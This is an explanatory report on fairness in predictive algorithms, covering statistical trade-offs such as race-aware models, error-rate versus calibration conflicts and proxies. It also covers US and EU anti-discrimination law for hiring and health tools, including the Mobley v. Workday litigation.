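Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a preference for fairness should change how an organisation uses a prediction, but not the prediction itself. Suppose a college has decided how many students to admit from each racial group. Whatever the numbers are, it does best by admitting the applicants from each group who are most likely to succeed, so it needs the most accurate ranking within each group. A college that cares a great deal about equity therefore wants the same predictor as one that does not care at all, and the two differ only in the cut-offs they apply to each group.

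In the researchers' own example, also about college admissions, including race improved both equity and efficiency. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) add in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* that blinding a predictor or restricting it during training may throw away useful information.

Including race in a model can improve its ranking even of people who are all of the same race, if another input predicts the outcome differently in different groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found such an input in predictions of colorectal cancer. They used data on 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69.1% of them Black. Of the Black participants, 5.9% reported a family history of the disease, compared with 8.4% of the White participants, even though Black participants developed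 the cancer more often. Black participants were also more likely to say they did not know their family history. This suggests that family history is less reliably recorded for Black patients, so doctors should be less reassured when a Black patient has no known history.

The researchers trained one model without race and another with two extra terms, one for being Black and one that let family history count differently for Black participants.

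| | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of cancer multiplied by, if a White participant reports a family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Odds of cancer multiplied by, if a Black participant reports a family history | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The blind model could use only one weight for family history, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. It therefore ranked Black participants with a reported family history above otherwise identical ones without it, although the report had almost no predictive value for them. A lower cut-off for Black patients would not correct that ranking. The blind model also underestimated Black participants' risk overall, while the model with race was better calibrated for both groups.

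However, ranking barely improved. The AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants, and neither model was much better than guessing. Poor family history records also cannot explain most of the change in who was flagged. Among people with no known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer. Even if one in ten of them had an unreported history that multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.80, as found for White participants, their average risk would rise by only about 8%. Zink and colleagues acknowledge other likely causes, including unequal screening and access to care. Their study is good evidence that the same input can mean different things for patients of different races, but most of the shift towards Black patients probably reflects a real difference in risk.

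Giving a model a person's gender or race does not guarantee that it will use the information well. In *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024), adding race as an input to models that describe the normal range of brain structure made the results more even, but the models remained racially biased.

A firm that wants to discriminate could also misuse information about gender or race. Rambachan and colleagues describe a regulator who can only tell firms which inputs they may use. If firms must disclose their full training data and procedure, the regulator does best to allow any input that predicts the outcome. Without that disclosure, allowing every such input may not be best, and a ban on using race has the advantage of being easier to check.

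### How few decisions race changes

A more accurate prediction is useful only if it changes what someone does. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) measured how often including race changes recommendations for three diseases. They made blind versions of established risk models by averaging the predictions over race. Removing race changed few recommendations, even though the blind predictions were clearly wrong for some groups. For example, they underestimated Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian patients' risk of breast and lung cancer.

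| Disease | Same recommendation with and without race | Net benefit of the blind model, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

One unit of benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has, or would develop, the disease. Intervening also has drawbacks, which equal *c* units for everyone, so its expected value for a person with risk *r* is *r* − *c*. Doctors should intervene when *r* is above the cut-off *c*. For heart disease, the recommended cut-off for prescribing statins is 7.5%.

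Suppose the cut-off for treatment is a risk of 7.5%, and a blind model puts a patient's risk at 7% when it is really 8%. The patient goes untreated and loses a net benefit of 0.08 − 0.075, or 0.005 units. The loss is small because anyone near the cut-off has almost as much to lose from treatment as to gain. Most people are not near the cut-off, and their recommendation stays the same.

Using race helps more when treatment is scarce. If there are only enough statins for people with a risk above 12%, a patient with a risk of 12.5% whom the blind model puts at 11.5% loses 0.125 − 0.075, or 0.05 units, which is ten times as much. In that scenario, the researchers estimate that using race would add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to the 533 that the blind model already provides. Without scarcity, no racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 patients for any of the three diseases.

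The study assumes that the models with race are accurate, which favours them, so the small gains from including race are good evidence that leaving it out often does little harm. The gains could be larger if some groups benefit more from treatment than others, a possibility the main calculation leaves out. When the study appeared, the American Heart Association had already released PREVENT, a set of race-free equations for heart disease. Judging by the study's figures, a sensible version of the switch to race-free equations would harm few patients, though even small average gains add up across a whole country.

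### Three measures of equal treatment

People who want to constrain a model's outputs must first choose what to equalise. Three measures are common for a model that flags people as being in need:

- Equal detection rate: the model flags the same share of the people in need in each group.
- Equal false-alarm rate: the model flags the same share of the people not in need in each group.
- Calibration: people with the same score are in need equally often, whatever their group. For a yes-or-no flag, this means in part that the same share of flagged people are in need in each group.

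Suppose two groups have 100 people each, with 40 in need in the first and 20 in the second. In each group, a model flags 75% of the people in need, and 75% of the people it flags are in need.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 40 | 20 |
| In need and flagged | 30 | 15 |
| All flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged but not in need | 10 | 5 |
| Not in need | 60 | 80 |
| False-alarm rate | 16.7% | 6.25% |

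A person in Group A who is not in need is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in Group B. Better programming cannot prevent this without changing one of the other figures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects them:

false-alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *d*,

where *p* is the share of the group in need, *v* the share of flagged people who are in need, and *d* the detection rate. If *v* and *d* are the same for both groups and *p* is not, the false-alarm rates have to differ.

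The same conflict arises for scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that are accurate probabilities within each group. Suppose that people in need have the same average score *x* in both groups, and that people not in need have the same average score *y*. In a group where a share *p* is in need, the overall average score must equal *p*, so

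*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which gives *y* / (1 − *x*) = *p* / (1 − *p*) unless *x* is 1.

The left side is the same for both groups, so *p* must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Their paper also proves that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal need in the two groups or nearly perfect prediction.

A public argument over COMPAS arose from this conflict. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be labelled high-risk. The developer replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, and both sides were right about the figures. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended.

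### Which measure to prefer

Supporters of equal error rates argue that people in the same position should have the same chance of being misjudged. In the example, nobody in Group A has done anything to deserve the extra false alarms. Which error matters more depends on the decision. A defendant can lose their freedom because of a false alarm, whereas in a care programme the greater harm is usually to a sick patient whom the model misses.

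*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that error rates can also affect people's choices. Suppose "in need" in the example meant "qualified" and a flag meant a job offer. Becoming qualified would raise a person's chance of an offer by about 69 percentage points in Group B (75 − 6.25) but only 58 in Group A (75 − 16.7). People in Group A would then have less reason to train, which could preserve the difference between the groups.

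Without calibration, the same score means different things for different groups, which gives whoever uses the score a reason to treat them differently. But an unfair score can easily be calibrated. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and White residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away reliable borrowers who live in poor areas.

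Blinding can determine which fairness measure a model satisfies. Pfohl and colleagues examine a case in which an illness produces the same signs in every group but is more common in some. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in every group. A model that uses only the test has the same detection and false-alarm rates in each group. But if 40% of Group A and 20% of Group B are ill, a positive result is correct 84% of the time in A and 67% in B. A model that also uses group membership can give each person the correct probability, but it then treats equally ill people differently depending on their group.

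Forcing that model's error rates to be equal means deliberately making some of its predictions worse. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* objects that this can mean treating low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or high-risk members of another as low-risk. The choice of group also matters. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), an earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, warns that rates that are equal overall can still differ among people with similar criminal records.

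### Constraints without access to the attribute

A simpler standard is to select the same share of each group. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) proves that the most accurate way to do this is to give each group its own cut-off, which requires knowing each person's group when deciding. Many methods avoid this requirement by using gender during training to balance the results and then withholding it from the finished model.

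A model that cannot see gender but is trained to hire men and women at equal rates can do so only by favouring features that are more common among women. Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated applicants. Past hiring had depended only on experience, and men averaged about 11 years while women averaged 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, so the model rewarded long hair. As a result, it rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience and hired some long-haired men with less.

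The hair-length example is unrealistic, but the same thing happened with real applications. The researchers took about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science and simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The balanced model rejected 43 people in the test data whom an unconstrained model would have admitted. Five of them were women whose other details resembled those of male applicants. The correction therefore worked against some untypical members of the group it was meant to help.

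Separate cut-offs avoid this because everyone stays in order within their own group. They were also somewhat more effective in the admissions data, where women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's without any constraint. The blind method raised this to at most 77.6%, while separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy and to almost 100% with a loss of accuracy below 1%. The comparison tested only one blind method, but the proof about cut-offs applies to all blind methods. It also applies to any company that balances results through proxies, as Meta does for advertisements, although better proxies would misclassify fewer people.

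*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) makes a broader objection to group standards. A developer who adjusts a model until a disparity disappears may never ask what caused it, and the adjustment could do harm in the long run. The best reply is that employers have to choose whom to interview now, even though the causes of a disparity may take decades to change.

### Changing the target

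The case for choosing a new target is that the other remedies keep the old one, even if it is biased. Giving a model applicants' gender makes it better at predicting who was hired, and so at reproducing any prejudice in those decisions. Zink and colleagues and the disease-risk study both accept that adding race may do harm when the target is biased. Kleinberg and Ludwig's argument for letting a predictor use race is also about predicting the right outcome.

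Rambachan and colleagues split the gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in the true outcome + gap in measurement error + gap in estimation error.

Measurement error lowered Black patients' predictions in the extra-care score because cost understated their illness. Estimation error occurs when the model predicts the recorded target incorrectly, and more data can reduce it. If the true outcome differs between groups, neither a new target nor more data will remove that difference.

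Past discrimination can even work in its victims' favour if a model is trained to predict a good target. Suppose an employer hired women only if they were clearly better than the men it hired. A model trained to predict who was hired would rate women lower. A model trained to predict how well the people hired went on to perform would rate women higher, because the women hired did better than men with similar résumés. Rambachan and colleagues make the same point about judges who release Black defendants only when the defendants pose an unusually low risk. This works only if the later outcome is measured fairly, which it would not be if the same prejudiced managers wrote the performance reviews.

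Organisations may not want the best target, and often no good one exists. Rambachan and colleagues note that a hospital or insurer may want to predict cost even when society would prefer it to predict illness. In criminal justice, developers sometimes predict arrests for violent crime instead of all arrests, because policing seems to distort violent-crime arrests less. This target is less biased but leaves out most offences.

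### Matching the remedy to the fault

When the target is biased, developers should first try to change it. Blinding the model leaves proxies through which it can learn the bias, and giving it the attribute helps it learn the bias more exactly. If no better target is available, developers can remove inputs that mainly predict the bias, or require equal selection rates, which work best with a separate cut-off for each group. Equal rates would have been right for the 500 equally skilled applicants in the first worked example, but they are harder to justify when nobody knows whether the groups are equally qualified.

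When an input is biased, developers should use a better measurement if one exists, such as cystatin C for kidney function. If none exists, gender or race can help the model interpret the biased input, as it did for family history. Blinding is a poor choice here because the model would have to interpret the same record the same way for everyone. But any correction based on gender or race has to be accurate for the people it is applied to, and developers should review it when the records improve.

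If the target and inputs are sound and the groups really differ in risk, whether to include gender or race depends on how much it improves the predictions. Gender improves breast cancer predictions a lot, and a model that could not distinguish men from women would be absurd. For many other predictions, race changes few recommendations and brings little benefit to the people affected, so a hospital could reasonably decide that avoiding entrenchment is worth losing that benefit. Runquist offers health systems criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model. Equal error rates are a poor standard when groups differ in risk, since accurate predictions will usually produce unequal ones.

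All these choices matter more when resources are scarce, because the cut-off depends on supply and may exclude people who would benefit greatly. Scarcity therefore increases both the benefit of an accurate term for race or sex and the harm of an inaccurate one. The kidney multiplier, for example, was too large and kept people off a waiting list on which every month of waiting counted.

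## What the law requires and which corrections it allows

A correction can be statistically sound and still be illegal. US and European law each restrict unequal treatment as well as neutral practices that produce unequal results. An organisation that uses gender or race to even out its results may therefore break the first rule while trying to obey the second.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results

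Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against race and sex discrimination at work. It covers disparate treatment (treating someone differently because of a protected attribute) and disparate impact (using a neutral practice that burdens one group more without sufficient justification). *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains that which claim a person can bring depends largely on intent.

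*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the three stages of a disparate impact claim. First, the applicant must show that a specific practice causes a significant statistical gap. The employer can then reply that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

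The legal distinction does not quite match the technical one between a model that uses gender and one whose results differ by gender. Amazon's résumé tool marked applicants down for the word "women's", but nobody has produced evidence that Amazon intended this. A woman suing over such a tool in the US would therefore probably have to claim disparate impact.

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination is a seemingly neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage and is not an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Meta was found to have discriminated indirectly in the Netherlands and France.

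Under EU law, direct discrimination does not require intent. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice ruled that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even if the employer's motive is financial. A model that penalised signs of pregnancy could therefore discriminate directly without receiving the applicant's gender.

### The four-fifths rule

Four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a pass rate for any group that is below four fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate is evidence of disparate impact.

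If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass a screen, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold. Ten more women would have to pass to reach it. The employer in the first worked example had the same ratio even after removing gender from its model.

The ratio is only a starting point, and courts also consider whether a gap could be due to chance.

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio | What the ratio leaves out |
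|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 | Chance is an unlikely explanation |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Chance could easily explain the gap |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 45,000 of 100,000 | 0.90 | Chance cannot explain the gap, and 5,000 fewer women pass |
| 98 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.92 | Women fail five times as often as men |

Combining jobs can hide a gap entirely. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for another. The ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher is 0.5 for each job, but it is 1 overall because 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women pass. In *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Sellers (2026) reports a similar warning from Stanford research that a hiring tool can pass an overall audit while systematically screening out particular groups.

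### When the correction is unequal treatment

The employer with a ratio of 0.6 could reach 0.8 by lowering the cut-off for women until ten more pass. Those ten would pass because of their gender, since a man with the same score would fail. In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests. Courts have not settled whether every algorithmic score is such a test. Still, separate cut-offs are among the legally riskiest corrections in US hiring, even though they are the most accurate way to equalise selection rates.

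In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered New Haven's decision to discard the results of firefighters' promotion exams because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. But the Court said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

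This suggests that developers can resolve this conflict by using data on gender and race to design and test a system, then applying the same rule to everyone. Randi Hyatt, a lawyer for employers quoted by ESG Dive, similarly says companies should keep their lawful equal-opportunity work but not "use protected characteristics as selection criteria".

| Correction | Does the decision depend on the person's own gender or race? | Likely position in US hiring |
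|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute and its proxies | No | Usually lawful, but no defence if the results are still unjustifiably unequal |
| Change the target or the other inputs | No | Usually lawful |
| Compare several models' results by group and choose the fairest | No, though group data influence the choice | Probably lawful before use, but largely untested in court |
| Give the model gender or race | Yes | Probably disparate treatment |
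| Re-rank people or use separate cut-offs by group | Yes | Probably disparate treatment, and perhaps a breach of the 1991 ban |

In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and a later case, the Supreme Court made an exception for limited, voluntary affirmative action plans that favoured under-represented groups. The EEOC withdrew its guidelines on such plans in mid-2026, but J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this does not reverse the Court's decisions. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

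In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in fields where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider each man's individual circumstances first. An automatic re-ranking system would have difficulty meeting that condition.

### Mobley v. Workday

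The leading US case concerns Workday, which sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports his claim that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday and was rejected each time, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which his lawyers say could have revealed his race.

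No court has found Workday's tools biased. The rulings so far decide what the applicants may argue and which evidence they may obtain.

Workday does not employ the people its software screens, so the court first had to decide whether anti-discrimination law applied to it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of its customers if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing applicants. Treating software differently from human decision-makers, she wrote, "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that she dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because knowing that a tool has harmful effects is not enough to prove intent. The disparate impact claims went ahead. The EEOC had opposed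 Workday's attempt to end the case.

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action on age discrimination. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), these applicants share the question of whether the system disadvantages older people, however much weight each employer gives the system's recommendations. Mobley needed only substantial allegations at this stage, and the ruling only let the court notify potential members. Workday could ask the judge to break up the group once both sides had gathered evidence.

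Workday also argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

### The June 2026 decision

On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that California's anti-discrimination law could apply to applicants who lived and sought jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that state law makes a vendor directly liable for its own conduct, so the applicants do not have to prove that its customers are liable too.

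She also let one applicant, Jill Hughes, pursue a disability claim based on proxies. Hughes alleges that hiring tools can infer poor health from gaps in employment, medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment.

This part of the ruling was narrower than news reports suggested. Duane Morris, the law firm where Maatman and colleagues work, points out that Workday did not challenge the proxy allegations as legally insufficient. Workday argued only that Hughes lacked permission to add them, and it lost. The judge therefore did not decide whether an employment gap is a proxy for disability, or whether Workday's software uses gaps in this way.

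Workday calls the lawsuit's claims false, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The company says that its tools make no hiring decisions, that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Ignoring protected traits would be a good defence against a claim of disparate treatment, but not against a claim of disparate impact.

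### What the applicants still have to prove

Mobley's long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, 100 failures in a row would happen less than 0.1% of the time. But if an applicant's chance were only 2% each time, it would happen about 13% of the time. To tell bias from a poor match, we would need to know how well he suited the jobs and how the software scored him.

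The applicants have had trouble getting better data. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that lawyer-client privilege protected the results of Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that the applicants also could not force Workday to hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to obtain those data on demand. It advises companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay confidential. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, however, advises employers to ask vendors for documents showing how they test for bias.

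In September 2026, the applicants asked the court to approve class actions for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. They allege that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing workforces, and that the tools may therefore reproduce past bias. Workday denies this. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job advertisement. If that is all it does, any bias is more likely to come from how people describe their skills than from past hiring decisions.

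Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- There is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined.
- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained none, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
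- Applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

The comparison between employers is unpersuasive because it covers people who joined a lawsuit about rejection, not a representative sample of applicants. People who joined such a lawsuit would be likely to report rejections everywhere. Proper evidence would compare pass rates by group, among similarly qualified people, with and without the features. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

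### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, but the federal government has since turned against claims like his. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal effects alone pressures employers into "race-based decision-making", which is the employer's side of the bind described above.

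The opinion proposes a much narrower test. An employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The applicant would need firm proof that the practice itself caused the gap, as well as an alternative that served the employer equally well. Most hiring scores would pass this test easily, since even a badly biased one saves recruiters time.

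The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar change for schools. On 31 July 2026, the government's personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations, NT Lakis reports. The EEOC planned to withdraw its version, with effect from January 2027 under the timetable the National Law Review described.

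The EEOC is also giving up the data on workers' race and sex that it had required many employers to report since 1966. In July, EEOC (2026) proposed ending these reports, and the commission has now voted 2–1 to do so, according to Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. The reports describe employees rather than applicants, so they could not show whether a screening tool was fair. But they could point to employers worth investigating. In the Workday case, the magistrate judge ordered the company to produce its own reports because they might show what it knew about disparities.

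Title VII remains in force, and it has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991. Private applicants can still sue, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. DLA Piper's *US federal* therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their results by group.

### State and city rules

State laws matter more as federal enforcement declines. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also forbids them to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires them to tell people when they use AI in these decisions.

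California's regulations on automated hiring took effect on 1 October 2025. They require employers to keep related records for four years, and they make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination case. An employer that relies on its test results in court would probably have to disclose them, so it may have to choose between keeping them confidential and using them in its defence.

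Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that imposes duties on both developers and users of systems that make important decisions about people. Legislators later moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to renegotiate it. A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

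### Whether New York City's audits have worked

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, under which an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule for sex, race and combinations of the two. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 may publish that result and keep using the tool.

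Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason to claim an exemption, because a published figure could help someone sue.

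Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but an audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found enforcement weak. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two about these tools in two years, probably because applicants rarely know how an employer screened them.

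There is little evidence on whether audits reduce bias, because so few employers have visibly carried them out. The evidence does show that a duty to publish achieves little if employers decide whether it applies to them and the regulator waits for complaints before acting.

### The US rule on patient care decision tools

In health care, a 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers simple formulas as well as AI. Since 1 May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or certain other attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

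The rule does not ban such inputs outright, so medicine has more freedom than hiring to use sex or race where it improves a prediction. But the duty to search for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs. It would cover the kidney equation because of its race multiplier. It would also cover the extra-care score, but only because that score used age and sex, which did not cause its racial disparity. The duty might not cover a similar score without those inputs, even if it predicted cost and ranked Black patients just as unfairly. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that score, but the hospital would have less reason to check it.

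Hospitals also depend on vendors for information about inputs and targets. Runquist offers them sample contract clauses and a checklist to use before buying a tool. These could secure that information even if federal requirements become narrower.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies many of the systems in these cases as high-risk, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates or triage emergency patients. Their developers will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent and correct them, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Unlike New York's law, the Act does not prescribe a particular ratio.

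These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will apply to hiring and emergency triage systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Existing equal-treatment law applies in the meantime.

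EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of especially sensitive data, which include ethnic origin and health but not gender. Without data on ethnicity, a developer cannot easily check whether its system disadvantages an ethnic group. The Act therefore allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

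This permission covers how data is handled and does not override the ban on direct discrimination. A developer can use applicants' ethnicity to find out that a model underrates one group, and then change the model's target or inputs. A developer who instead gave members of that group extra points would still have to justify the unequal treatment under the ordinary rules.
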